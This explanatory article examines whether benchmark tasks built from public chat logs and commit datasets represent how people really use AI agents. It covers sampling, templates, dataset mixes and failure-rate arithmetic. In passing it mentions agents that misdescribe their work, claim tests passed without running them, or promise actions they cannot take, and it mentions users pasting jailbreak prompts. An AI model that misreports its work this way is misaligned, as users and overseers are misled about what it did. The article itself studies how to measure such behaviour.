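# How well benchmark prompts drawn from public chat and code datasets represent real use of AI agents

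## What is a seeded benchmark prompt, and what could it represent?

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) describes a coding agent as having tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. Some benchmark makers write their tasks from scratch, while others build each task around a seed, which is an existing prompt, conversation or code change. Many of these seeds come from public collections of chatbot conversations and public records of code changes.

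Seeds are appealing because real people wrote them for reasons unrelated to testing. Whether readers can treat the benchmark's failure rate as the rate that users will encounter depends on who wrote the seeds, what the benchmark makers did to them, and what kind of conclusion they want to draw.

### Two seeds, followed to a finished task

The two tasks below are illustrations: the seeds are real, the tasks hypothetical.

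On 10 April 2023, somebody asked GPT-4 for a very long, detailed shooting script for a film scene in the style of John Waters, with a character who prepares omelettes. The conversation is in *WildChat* (2024), a corpus of a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing their transcripts. To turn this message into an agent task, a benchmark maker might give the model a file editor and a folder containing a page of budget notes. The maker could also write a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, saying that the model is the assistant of a small production company. A sentence added to the end of the request could ask the model to read the notes and save the script as a file. These changes and additions are called augmentation. Because there is no single correct script, the maker uses an LLM judge, a language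 model that labels or scores another model's output according to written instructions. The judge might check whether the file exists, whether the scene fits the budget, and whether the agent's closing message describes its work truthfully.

The second seed is a commit, a saved change to code with a short note from the developer. It comes from BigCode's *CommitPackFT*, a collection of commits whose notes resemble instructions. The note reads "Change to sin() function with noise". The old file plotted 20 random points, and the new one plots 30 points scattered closely around a sine curve. The benchmark maker gives the agent the old file, uses the note as the request, and writes a verifier, a program that checks whether the agent solved the task. Suppose the verifier runs the edited file and accepts it if every point lies within 0.5 of the curve. The developer's version passes because its noise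 has a standard deviation of only 0.1. An agent that adds a sine curve but keeps the old file's noise, which has a standard deviation of 1, will almost certainly fail, although the note doesn't specify a noise level.

Larger coding tasks have the same parts. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an executable task as a state of the code and its dependencies, together with tools, a specification and a verifier. It rebuilds old code changes as new tasks, and keeps a task only if its target tests pass on the healthy code, fail once the change is undone, and pass again after a repair.

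Neither the film fan nor the developer asked an agent for any of this. The film fan wanted text in a chat window, and the developer's note describes a change already made. Real work with an agent also tends to continue past the opening request, whereas both illustrative tasks stop there. A session is one continuous piece of work between a user and an agent. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions, records the user's successive prompts, the agent's replies, and tool calls such as file edits, shell commands and code searches.

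### Why outside evaluators use public data

Companies that run AI products can see what users ask for by looking at their production traffic, the conversations and sessions that users have with a released system. For example, *Wink* (2026), a paper on misbehaving coding agents, used LLM classifiers on 10% of daily production traffic, about 8,000 recorded agent runs, to count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred.

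Outside evaluators generally cannot draw prompts from the conversations of an agent's own users, because those conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), of OpenAI, write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that laboratories usually cannot share them with academics or safety organisations. Published studies do not help much. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) covers 4,782 sessions of developers using a coding agent from JetBrains, which makes programming software, but only as anonymised aggregate statistics. That leaves outside evaluators with invented prompts or public ones. Sheahan and Carroll note that hand-written and synthetic prompts can be narrow, and that a model may recognise them as tests. Public conversations are a reasonable answer to both problems, but they come from people other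 than the agent's own users, usually talking to an older system.

### Coverage, ranking and rate

A benchmark can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest, coverage, is that the benchmark contains the kinds of request that occur in real use, whatever their frequency. A stronger claim, ranking, is that the benchmark puts models in the same order that users would find. The strongest, rate, is that the benchmark rate (the share of test runs in which a behaviour occurs) is an estimate of the deployment rate (the share of real conversations or sessions in which it occurs).

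To see how they differ, suppose that 90% of the requests to a product are quick questions and 10% ask for file edits, while a benchmark has equal numbers of both.

| Model | Fails on questions | Fails on file edits | Benchmark rate (50/50 mix) | Deployment rate (90/10 mix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 2.9% |
| B | 2% | 30% | 16.0% | 4.8% |
| C | 3% | 10% | 6.5% | 3.7% |

Each overall rate averages a model's two failure rates, weighted by the share of each kind of request. For model A in deployment, that gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. The benchmark covers both kinds of request and correctly ranks A ahead of B, but its estimate of A's failure rate is 3.6 times too high. It also ranks A and C in the wrong order, because C is better than A at file edits and the benchmark has five times too many of them.

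If the mix is corrected to 90/10, but 1% of real requests are of a kind the benchmark lacks, such as reminders, and A fails on half of those, then A's true failure rate is about 3.4%, compared with 2.9% on the benchmark. The benchmark still gives a decent estimate of the overall rate, even though it contains none of the requests on which A fails most often.

Chat logs are a poor source of reminder requests. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models promise things they have no means of doing, which required requests for action after the conversation ends, such as "tell me when the build finishes". They searched *WildChat* and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of about a million conversations, but no candidate from either survived human review. People had asked those chatbots to produce text, not to act later. The final 293 requests came from voice-assistant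 commands (114), customer-support messages (26) and hand-written templates (153). Four small open-weight models, given no tools and no information about their own runtime, failed in 45.9% of responses, typically by promising something they couldn't do or claiming to have done it already. This is good evidence of how such models respond to reminder requests, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many people make them.

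Some test makers deliberately aim for coverage. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model keeps to an assigned role, such as a tutor who must not give complete solutions. It crosses 16 combinations of user behaviour with four rules of the role to make a grid of 64 cells, then steers new simulated conversations towards the cells with the fewest tests so far. Every campaign covered at least 89% of the grid. When the researchers instead asked a language model to invent difficult users freely, coverage fell to between 39% and 69%. The grid is clearly better for finding faults, but because it gives rare behaviour as much attention as common behaviour, the share of faulty conversations it produces does not estimate how often ordinary users see faults.

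Changing only how runs are scored can also shift success rates while leaving the ranking of models mostly intact. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same 178 requests from users of a scientific agent and had three LLM judges score every run. The strictest judge marked 22.2% of runs as fully successful, and the most lenient marked 48.9%. The order of the models hardly changed between judges, except that the top two swapped places. No human scored the runs, so nobody knows which success rate a working scientist would agree with. I would trust the middle and bottom of the ranking, but neither percentage.

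### Representative of what?

Representativeness is how closely the share of each kind of request in a benchmark matches its share in a deployment distribution, the mix of requests and contexts in a system's real use. The term means little unless one specifies the product, the users, the period, and the unit of counting. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends sampling tasks to represent the whole space of tasks, and found that 27.0% of the benchmarks it reviewed used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items were at hand.

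The product matters because people use different products differently. Slinko and colleagues sorted user messages by intent, first in the JetBrains sessions and then in three public collections of coding sessions. The mix of intents visibly differed across the four datasets. They conclude that no coding benchmark can be realistic for everybody, and that benchmark makers should name a use case and measure it.

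Whether benchmark prompts are representative can depend on which users they are meant to represent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a word-based measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the chat queries, so they are a poor sample of ordinary use. They might still be a good sample of what attackers send, as the paper acknowledges, but there is no large public corpus of real attacks to check them against.

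The age of the conversations is easier to overlook. Sheahan and Carroll compare *WildChat* conversations, which they date to between April 2023 and May 2024, with production traffic from two to three years later.

The unit of counting (message, session or user) affects both the mix of conversations in a sample and the rate of mistakes. In the JetBrains data, 50.9% of sessions contain a single user message and 33% contain at least three. Given roughly 14,000 messages in all, those longer sessions must hold about 70% of the messages. A random sample of sessions will therefore consist mostly of short exchanges, while a random sample of messages will come mostly from long sessions. The rate of mistakes also depends on the unit. If an agent makes some mistake in 1% of its replies, independently each time, a session with eight replies has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one, and a user who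 works through ten such sessions has a 55% chance of seeing at least one.

### Where the mix can shift

Once the target is defined, a benchmark can diverge from it at four points: who contributed the data, which seeds the makers kept, how they changed them, and what environment the agent runs in. Brueckner and colleagues tried hard to stay close to real use, with users' own words and attached files, but their study still diverged from it at all four points.

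Their contributors were the users of one product, K-Dense Web, in a single week. This is a fair sample of K-Dense Web use, but they acknowledge that it does not represent science as a whole. Public collections also depend on people choosing to take part. The developers in *SWE-chat* had opted into public logging of their sessions, which makes them early adopters who may work differently from other developers.

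Brueckner and colleagues then drew 200 sessions at random and kept the 178 that ran under all nine models, so a refusal by any one model removed the request for all. This makes the comparison between models fair but loses the requests closest to the companies' safety limits. Coding benchmarks lose seeds for more technical reasons. Qi and colleagues turned 900 of 1,130 eligible code changes into working tasks and lost the rest to broken environments, failed tests and similar obstacles. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately filtered out simple factual questions and other queries that need no contact with an outside system, because its tasks were meant for agents with tools.

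Brueckner and colleagues kept the wording of each first message but discarded the rest of the session. Other makers change much more. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), real logs supply only the scenario; a language model writes the user's requests around a chosen set of tools, and experts then revise them. In one revised example, a question about today's weather in Beijing is followed by "How about Shanghai?", which makes sense only after the earlier question. Such editing can make a prompt sound more natural, but the maker alone decides how often that kind of prompt appears. To get a baseline, Yang and colleagues had a language model label 1,000 *WildChat* dialogues, and it found vague, contradictory or otherwise awkward user behaviour in 22.6% of them. A benchmark with a larger share of awkward users is harder than the logs in this respect, whatever its subject matter.

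Finally, a benchmark can match users' requests and still differ from real use in its environment. K-Dense Web gives its agent access to more than 200 databases and a set of scientific skills. Brueckner and colleagues ran the nine models without either, in a standard harness, the software that passes messages and tool calls between a model and its computer. Their scores therefore apply to the models in that harness, and users of the product may see better or worse results. Even a small change to the environment can change the failure rate. When Tang and colleagues added a few sentences of factual information to the system prompt of the open-weight models without tools, including that the model runs only when the user sends a message, failures on the same requests fell by nearly half.

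## Who and what is in the public chat datasets?

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each come from a free chatbot website whose visitors agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. The two websites attracted different groups of people, and neither group is a random sample of chatbot users.

### Two free chatbots

Researchers from Cornell University, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere collected WildChat from two chatbots they hosted on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where machine-learning developers demonstrate their work. One chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree to the collection and sharing of their data, then separately confirm that the researchers could publish it. The first full version holds 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, dated from 9 April 2023 to the end of April 2024. GPT-3.5 answered about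 three quarters of them, partly because the researchers suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 to save money.

According to the *WildChat* paper, most visitors probably had some connection with IT, because the chatbots were on Hugging Face. Links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums, and anonymity may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make on a site that required registration. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages, about twice the rate in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and most of the flagged messages were sexual. Only 53% of the turns (one user message and its reply) are in English, while 13% are in Chinese and 12% in Russian.

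The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from a site where visitors could chat with one model, choose two to compare, or talk to two anonymous models picked at random (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, 2023). The site served 25 models between April and August 2023, and visitors consented by accepting its terms of use. The default was Vicuna, an open model. Vicuna-13B answered 490,712 of the million conversations, while GPT-4 answered 7,304. Zheng and colleagues write that most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyses the English conversations and accordingly treats them as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models.

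Benchmark makers can give a newer model only the prompts, without the old replies, as Zheng and colleagues suggest. This works best for opening messages, because later ones react to what Vicuna or GPT-3.5 had just written, including its mistakes. About 41% of the conversations in WildChat's first version have more than one turn.

### Which WildChat?

Two papers that both name WildChat as their source may have used quite different data. The researchers kept the chatbots running after the first version, and the expanded release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Despite the name, the public data that other researchers have analysed contain about 3.2 million conversations. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact count as 3,199,860. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) uses the name WildChat-4.8M, but the conversations it kept and removed also add up to 3.2 million.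 In these studies, "3.2M" and "4.8M" refer to the same dataset, which differs a great deal from the first version.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat, first version | WildChat, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 | 3,199,860 |
| Period | April–August 2023 | April 2023–April 2024 | April 2023–July 2025 |
| Models | 25, about half the conversations with Vicuna | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 to o1 |
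| Turns per conversation (mean) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Length of user message (mean, in tokens) | 70 | 296 | 1,993 |
| Metadata | Model, language, moderation results, privacy-redaction flag | Time, model, language, country and state, hashed IP address, browser details | Time, model, language, country and state, hashed IP address |

Between the two versions of WildChat, the average user message became nearly seven times as long, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), while conversations came to have fewer turns. Automated use, which the next part describes, is a likelier cause than a sudden change in how ordinary people chat.

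The metadata determine what benchmark makers can do about such problems. WildChat includes hashed IP addresses, fixed codes that replace the real ones, so benchmark makers can group conversations that probably came from the same person and limit how many seeds any one address supplies. They can also keep only conversations from a certain country or month. The fields that Zheng and colleagues list for LMSYS-Chat-1M include neither a time nor a user identifier, so fifty similar prompts could come from fifty people or from one. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how chatbot users form habits, uses WildChat partly for this reason.

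Even in WildChat, an IP address only roughly identifies a person, because several people can share one and some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. Neither WildChat nor the LMSYS dataset records whether replies were useful. The LMSYS site asked some visitors to vote for the better of two replies, but its dataset of a million conversations doesn't include the votes.

### Template traffic

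Much of the expanded WildChat consists of large groups of near-identical prompts that scripts send or that people copy from a shared template. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if it was one of at least 100 that began with exactly the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which cover 39% of the dataset, or about 1.25 million conversations.

The largest template, an instruction to play "Zexy", a playful member of a chat group for the game Blockman Go, accounts for 200,698 conversations. Others are instructions to decide whether a text is a job description, write about a film in Russian, or put recipe ingredients into a standard format. People seem to have connected the free chatbot to their own software. Nine of the ten largest templates appear in intense bursts after September 2024.

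The exception is the second largest, with 145,547 conversations containing requests for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, had already revealed a cluster of Midjourney requests in the first version of WildChat. Some of the copying in that version was plainly done by people, who pasted in well-known "jailbreak" prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. 211 users sent one of these a total of 3,903 times. LMSYS-Chat-1M also contains repeated prompts, though it is unknown how many. Zheng and colleagues chose not to filter anything out of that dataset. When they sorted a sample of its prompts into 20 topic clusters, two contained many prompts from the same template, possibly sent by scripts.

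Hicke and Tomlinson wanted to study how people's habits change, so they needed to exclude scripts. Removing templated conversations shrank the bursts by more than half, but the numbers of conversations and apparent users remained abnormally high. Their rule for detecting templates misses any script whose text varies within the first 500 characters. They therefore dropped everything from September 2024 on and left the smaller number of earlier templates in place. As a result, they lost the most recent eleven months of data, including the conversations with the newest models.

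If a benchmark maker sampled 1,000 seeds at random from the whole expanded dataset, about 390 would come from templates and about 63 would be Zexy prompts. Removing near-duplicates helps, but it also changes the mix in other ways. A company that sells model access to software developers may see a lot of template traffic in production, so a sample without templates would not represent its use. For an assistant that people talk to directly, however, 63 Zexy prompts in 1,000 is far too many.

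### How the mix differs from ordinary use

The most direct comparison with ChatGPT is in an appendix to *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a paper about step-by-step instructions. *How2Everything* takes 23 categories of request from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) and applies the same classification rules to LMSYS-Chat-1M and the expanded WildChat. The table shows the 15 categories in which at least one dataset differs from ChatGPT by three percentage points or more. In the other eight, neither dataset differs from ChatGPT by more than 1.5 points. The rows are ordered from the requests WildChat underrepresents most to those it overrepresents most.

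| Type of request (% of conversations) | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat, expanded | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 13.5 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| How-to advice | 5.5 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 1.4 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Personal writing or communication | 7.4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Tutoring or teaching | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| Questions about the model | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Games and role play | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
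| Translation | 1.4 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Creating an image | 0.6 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Writing an argument or summary | 7.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Editing or critique of supplied text | 6.5 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Computer programming | 13.2 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Fiction | 7.1 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Data analysis | 1.9 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| Greetings and chitchat | 5.8 | 8.1 | 2.0 |

About 32% of the conversations in either dataset would have to change category to match ChatGPT's mix across all 23 categories. The two datasets also differ from each other by about 26%, so they are not samples of the same population of chatbot users. Their differences from ChatGPT are what one would expect given who used the sites. Programming is two to three times as common as in ChatGPT, and fiction is more than four times as common. Requests about health and self-care make up only 11 of every 1,000 conversations in WildChat, compared with 57 of every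 1,000 in ChatGPT. Questions about the model itself are almost twelve times as common in LMSYS-Chat-1M as in ChatGPT, which is consistent with people visiting that site to test models.

However, the WildChat column may not represent WildChat's human visitors, because Chang and colleagues do not mention removing template traffic. That traffic probably inflates the share for creating images. Image requests are more common in WildChat than in ChatGPT, even though WildChat's chatbots replied in text. The Midjourney template makes up about 4.5% of the dataset and could account for most of these requests. Templates may also explain the high share of data analysis.

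Hicke and Tomlinson avoid the worst of this problem with their cut-off date, but they still find a large gap. They compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, held in its English-language interface from April to September 2024. GPT-4o-mini labelled each conversation by purpose and subject. Among Copilot users active on ten days or fewer, 5.1% of conversations were about programming and 3.5% about creative writing. Among equally infrequent WildChat users, the shares were 14.5% and 21.6%. Travel was more common in Copilot (3.2% against 0.6%), as were questions about the home and cars (4.9% against 1.2%).

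WildChat's conversations looked most like those of Copilot's heaviest users, who were active on at least 26 days. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between WildChat's mix of subjects and Copilot's was 0.19 for heavy users and 0.28 for light users, where zero means the two mixes are identical. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat overrepresents "power" users and that findings from it may not apply to the average person.

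Some of the gap between WildChat and Bing Copilot is the difference between a chat product and a search product. Copilot was part of a search engine, and simple factual lookups made up about half to three fifths of its conversations. But WildChat also has a larger share of programming and fiction than ChatGPT does. Since ChatGPT and Copilot have little in common besides a broad public, WildChat very likely overrepresents programming and fiction.

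The Copilot data also suggest how a chat log goes out of date. Lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of requests within six months, mostly because new users had different habits. Individual users changed their habits very little. A dataset whose collection ended in 2023 therefore lacks requests from people who started using chatbots later, as well as the newer things its own users went on to do.

Any such comparison depends on sorting both datasets into the same categories. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that more than a third of the English conversations in WildChat's first release involve fiction, compared with the 6.0% in the table. They used an earlier release than the table does, looked only at English, and counted role play, fan fiction and erotica. The ChatGPT categories put each conversation in a single class and separate role play from fiction. A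 few heavy users supply much of the fiction, including one who submitted variations on the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations. Comparing "more than a third" with ChatGPT's 1.4% would greatly overstate the difference.

Failure rates on WildChat prompts could still match those in real use even when the subject matter differs. If a model makes a particular mistake equally often on every subject, the mix of subjects hardly matters. Experiments are needed to find out whether this holds.

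### How many conversations are about coding?

Published figures for the share of coding conversations in WildChat range from under 7% to over 18%. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) built its CodeChat dataset from the expanded version by keeping every conversation in which a reply contained a code block labelled with a programming language. This gave 587,568 conversations, or 18.4%. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found code blocks in 82,843 of 837,989 conversations from the first version, or 9.9%.

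Khanmohammadi and colleagues found half as much code even though their detection rule was looser: they also accepted code blocks without a language name and used a classifier to identify the language. This suggests that the difference comes mainly from the data. The expanded version adds newer models, newer users and a lot of template traffic, some of which asks for output in a fixed format. JSON, a format for structured data, is as common in CodeChat as Python, at 20% each, followed by Bash commands at 16%. A script's request to extract names from financial texts and return them in JSON would count as a developer's conversation.

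The share also depends on the rule for counting a conversation as coding. In the first version, a classifier applied to users' opening requests in a sample of 1,000 conversations labeled 6.7% of the English ones as coding, compared with the 9.9% with code blocks. In the expanded version, Chang and colleagues put 8.8% under programming, compared with the 18.4% with code blocks. Looking for code in the replies counts requests for structured data as coding and misses programming questions that the model answered in prose. The figures based on requests are therefore better for estimating how often people ask for programming help. The larger sets of conversations with code blocks are more useful for collecting seeds that contain code, but 18.4% doesn't measure the demand for coding.

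### What chat without tools leaves out

The chatbots in both datasets could only write text. They had no access to the user's files, a shell or a browser. The logs therefore contain no tool calls, error messages from commands, requests for permission or half-finished changes to a project. Filtering or reweighting the logs cannot show how often an agent deletes the wrong file or reports a test as passed without running it. To measure such behaviour, a benchmark maker has to supply files, tools and situations in which an agent could fail in these ways.

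The lack of tools also shaped what people typed. To get help with a program, they had to describe it or paste it in, then run the result themselves and report any errors. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 cases in which a syntax error in the model's code was gone from its next reply. In 23.0% of them, the user had pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix, and in another 11.0%, the user had asked for the complete code. An agent that runs its own code would catch many of these errors before the user saw them, and an agent that edits files has no need to print the complete program. Users would send fewer of those messages and more of other kinds, such as complaints that the agent changed something it shouldn't have. Zhong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code.

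People also rarely ask a system for what it obviously cannot do, which is why Tang and colleagues found no requests for the system to act later when they searched for them. These logs are therefore a good source of subjects, languages and natural phrasing for an agent benchmark, and of problems that arise in conversation alone, such as invented facts, but they are poor evidence of what people delegate to a system that can act.

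### Shared conversations as a newer source

Newer public data better reflect current products. Yan and colleagues collected 142,808 conversations that people had published through the share buttons of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They found the links through the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages. The conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025, cover 95 languages and average 4.6 turns, compared with 1.6 in the expanded WildChat. Because they come from the actual products, they also show differences between products that data from a single website would not. Requests for information make up 63.3% of messages to Perplexity, a search-based service, but 34.2% of those to ChatGPT.

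The records vary with what each product puts on a shared page. ChatGPT and Grok pages include the time of each turn, and the model version is available for those two and Gemini. Perplexity and Grok pages keep links to sources, while Claude pages keep code that the model produced as separate documents. About half of the Perplexity conversations and 57% of the Grok ones include sources, which leave at least some trace of tool use. However, a list of sources doesn't show what the system searched for, everything the search returned or which results the system ignored.

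The selection is severe, and it happens after the model has replied. People who share a link have already seen the reply, whereas WildChat's visitors agreed to publication before they typed anything. Yan and colleagues expect people who share links to favour conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, and the moderation tool flagged only 2.9% of user messages, less than half of WildChat's rate. People may also share replies because they are ridiculous. Either way, how well the original model did affects which prompts are in the dataset, which is a serious drawback for estimating failure rates. The balance between products is also arbitrary, since ChatGPT supplies 72% of the conversations and Claude supplies only 946 conversations.

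Yan and colleagues recommend using their dataset alongside WildChat because the two have different biases. Comparing results from both is a sensible check, since one that holds in both is less likely to be an artifact of how either dataset was collected. Combining them into one pool of seeds is harder to justify, because the proportions would reflect how many conversations each team collected, and neither dataset contains the work people do with an agent in their own files.

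## What do commit datasets record, and how do commits become tasks?

Unlike the chat logs, public code repositories contain work that people did in their own files. A repository holds a project's files and their history, which is a series of commits. Each commit preserves the code before and after a change, along with the developer's note, called the commit message. To turn a commit into a task for a coding agent, a benchmark can use the earlier code as the starting files, the message as the request and the later code as the correct answer. The starting files are real, but the message is rarely a request, and CommitPackFT keeps only a small and unusual part of what developers commit.

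### From 57.7 million commits to 702,062

CommitPackFT is a filtered version of a much larger collection, CommitPack. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *OctoPack* that they wanted examples for training language models to follow instructions about code. They were not aiming for a representative sample of developers' work. They started from a record of GitHub activity up to 2016, filtered it by licence, and dropped commits that changed more than one file or had messages such as "update" and "initial commit", which left 57.7 million commits. Stricter rules then cut the number to 702,062, or about 1 in 82 (the paper also gives a total of 742,273).

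The table lists the main rules from both steps. Muennighoff and colleagues don't report how many commits each rule removed, but we can infer from each rule what kind of work it removes.

| Rule | Work that it removes |
|---|---|
| Only one file changes | Features that span several files, fixes that come with a test in another file |
| The message opens with a verb from a fixed list, such as "add", "fix" or "remove" | Changes described by their symptom ("Crash on empty input") |
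| The message has at least five words | Tersely described changes ("Fix typo") |
| The message has no issue numbers or web links | Changes that answer a bug report or feature request |
| The message doesn't name the file | Changes whose author says where the edit belongs |
| Old and new code together have 50 to 768 tokens | Almost any work in a long file |
| The message doesn't mention "work in progress" | Openly unfinished work |
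| Nine in ten version updates go | Routine release work |
| The data end in 2016 | Work with newer languages, libraries and tools |

The length limit is probably the most harmful restriction for an agent benchmark. The average file in CommitPack had about 3,270 words before the commit changed it, compared with 59 in CommitPackFT. Much of the difficulty in a large project is finding the right place to edit, and a 59-word file has few places to search.

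The rules also changed the mix of languages. YAML, a format for configuration files, rose from 4.5% of commits to 16.3%, while C++ fell from 4.2% to 0.7%. Only 48 of 94,000 changes to Jupyter notebooks, which data scientists use to combine code with its results, remained. The length limit is a likely cause, since configuration files are often short and notebooks are long.

The rule against issue numbers makes sense for training, because a model can't look up what "issue 412" refers to. But a cited issue often contains a written request for the change, so the rule removes many of the commits for which a benchmark maker could have found out what people asked for.

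### What is wrong with the messages

Even the messages that survive make thin instructions, like the request for a sine curve with an unspecified amount of noise.

*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces CanItEdit, a benchmark of 105 hand-written Python editing problems, and EditPackFT, a stricter selection from the 56,025 Python commits in CommitPackFT. EditPackFT leaves out commits in which the old or new file was empty, nothing had changed, the new code contained "TODO", "FIXME" or "BUG", or Python could not parse the new code. Only 22,602 commits, about 40%, remained. The first rule excludes commits that create new files. The last may have removed a lot of Python 2 code, which was still common in 2016 and which current versions of Python often can't parse.

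The remaining messages average 10 tokens. By comparison, the instructions that Cassano and colleagues wrote to resemble users' typical, brief requests average 36 tokens, and their detailed instructions average 82. Messages in CommitPackFT as a whole are similarly short, so the extra filtering is not why the remaining ones are short.

Commits2023FT provides longer and more recent examples than EditPackFT. It contains 24,129 changes to Python files, filtered from 416,792 collected from openly licensed repositories. Its files average 119 lines, compared with 29 in EditPackFT, and its commit messages average 23 tokens. It also introduces a new problem. When a commit changed several files, the dataset keeps only one of them, so the message may describe changes that the remaining file doesn't show.

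Training on commits has given mixed results. When Cassano and colleagues trained a version of DeepSeekCoder that had not yet learned to follow instructions on the EditPackFT dataset, its success rate on CanItEdit's detailed instructions rose from 32.6% to 47.1%. Aggarwal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits*, report only "limited improvements" from CommitPackFT, which they attribute to uninformative commit messages and to the limited quality and diversity of code on GitHub.

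Their own figures look worse than that. They started with a DeepSeekCoder model that could already follow instructions, and after training on CommitPackFT it scored lower on all three editing benchmarks:

| Benchmark (% solved) | Before training | After CommitPackFT | After synthetic edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalFix | 71.3 | 59.8 | 68.3 |
| CanItEdit | 38.1 | 37.6 | 41.4 |
| Aider | 43.6 | 21.1 | 33.8 |

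Training on the synthetic edits, in which language models wrote both the code and the instructions, gave better results than training on the commits but still lowered two of the three scores. So part of the loss comes from the training itself, which can make a model lose abilities it had learned earlier. The different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement with Cassano and colleagues. Neither experiment tests the commit messages separately from the code, so these results are weak evidence about the messages.

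The missing detail is a more serious problem in benchmarks than in training. One vague example among 700,000 does little harm in training, but in a benchmark, a strict verifier marks good answers to a vague request as failures.

### A commit is an accepted result

Developers write commit messages after making the change, for people who will read the project's history. By then they know what was wrong, which file caused it and which solution worked. Somebody asking for help often knows none of this. The message "Fix rounding in invoice totals" might describe the solution to a problem that a user first raised by asking "Why is this customer's bill off by a cent?"

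Much of what developers ask an agent for never reaches a commit. Explaining how some code works leaves no change to save, and neither does tracing a crash to a problem with the user's own computer. Developers may also try three designs and commit one, or give up and delete everything. Zi, Wu and colleagues (2025), whose *AgentPack* collects code changes that people made with agents, likewise say that failed attempts to use an agent probably never reached GitHub.

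This selection affects failure rates as well as coverage. Suppose developers send an agent 100 requests, of which 40 are questions, 45 lead to changes that the developers commit, and 15 lead to changes that they abandon. If the agent misdescribes its work in 2% of its answers to questions, 4% of the committed changes and 20% of the abandoned ones, its deployment failure rate is 0.40 × 2% + 0.45 × 4% + 0.15 × 20% = 5.6%. Over half of these failures occur in work that left no commit. A benchmark that sampled the committed changes perfectly would give 4%. A benchmark can also overestimate the deployment rate. If the developers had committed all 60 changes, with the same 4% failure rate, the deployment rate would be 3.2%, compared with the benchmark's 4%.

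Commits also don't correspond one-to-one with requests. Zi and colleagues note that people often put several unrelated edits into a single commit, and a developer can spread one piece of work over several. Counting commits therefore doesn't show how often people ask for each kind of work.

### Turning a commit into an agent task

LaBash, Rosedale and colleagues (2024) use a straightforward method in *RES-Q*, a benchmark of 100 tasks from 14 GitHub repositories.

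Each task starts from a chosen change, with the project restored to its state before that change, called the base commit. A solution commit contains the finished work. Other commits may lie between the two, so one task can cover work that the developer did in several steps. The agent receives the entire project, which at the median has 55 files and about 6,500 lines of code, and has to find out where to edit. A benchmark that used only the single file in a CommitPackFT record would leave out this search.

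Next, LaBash and colleagues write a new request by hand. They describe their requests as intentionally vague and mostly one sentence long. Their worked example, however, is quite precise. It is a request for a method called `edit_application_info` in a particular class of `http.py`, and it specifies the method's arguments, the address it should contact and the return value.

The need for automatic tests explains much of this precision. LaBash and colleagues write a test suite for each task and set up a suitable version of Python with the libraries the project needs. They check that the suite fails on the base commit and passes on the solution commit. An agent succeeds if its changes apply cleanly to the project and the suite passes. A test has to call a new method by name, so if the request left the name open, an agent could write a good method under another name and fail.

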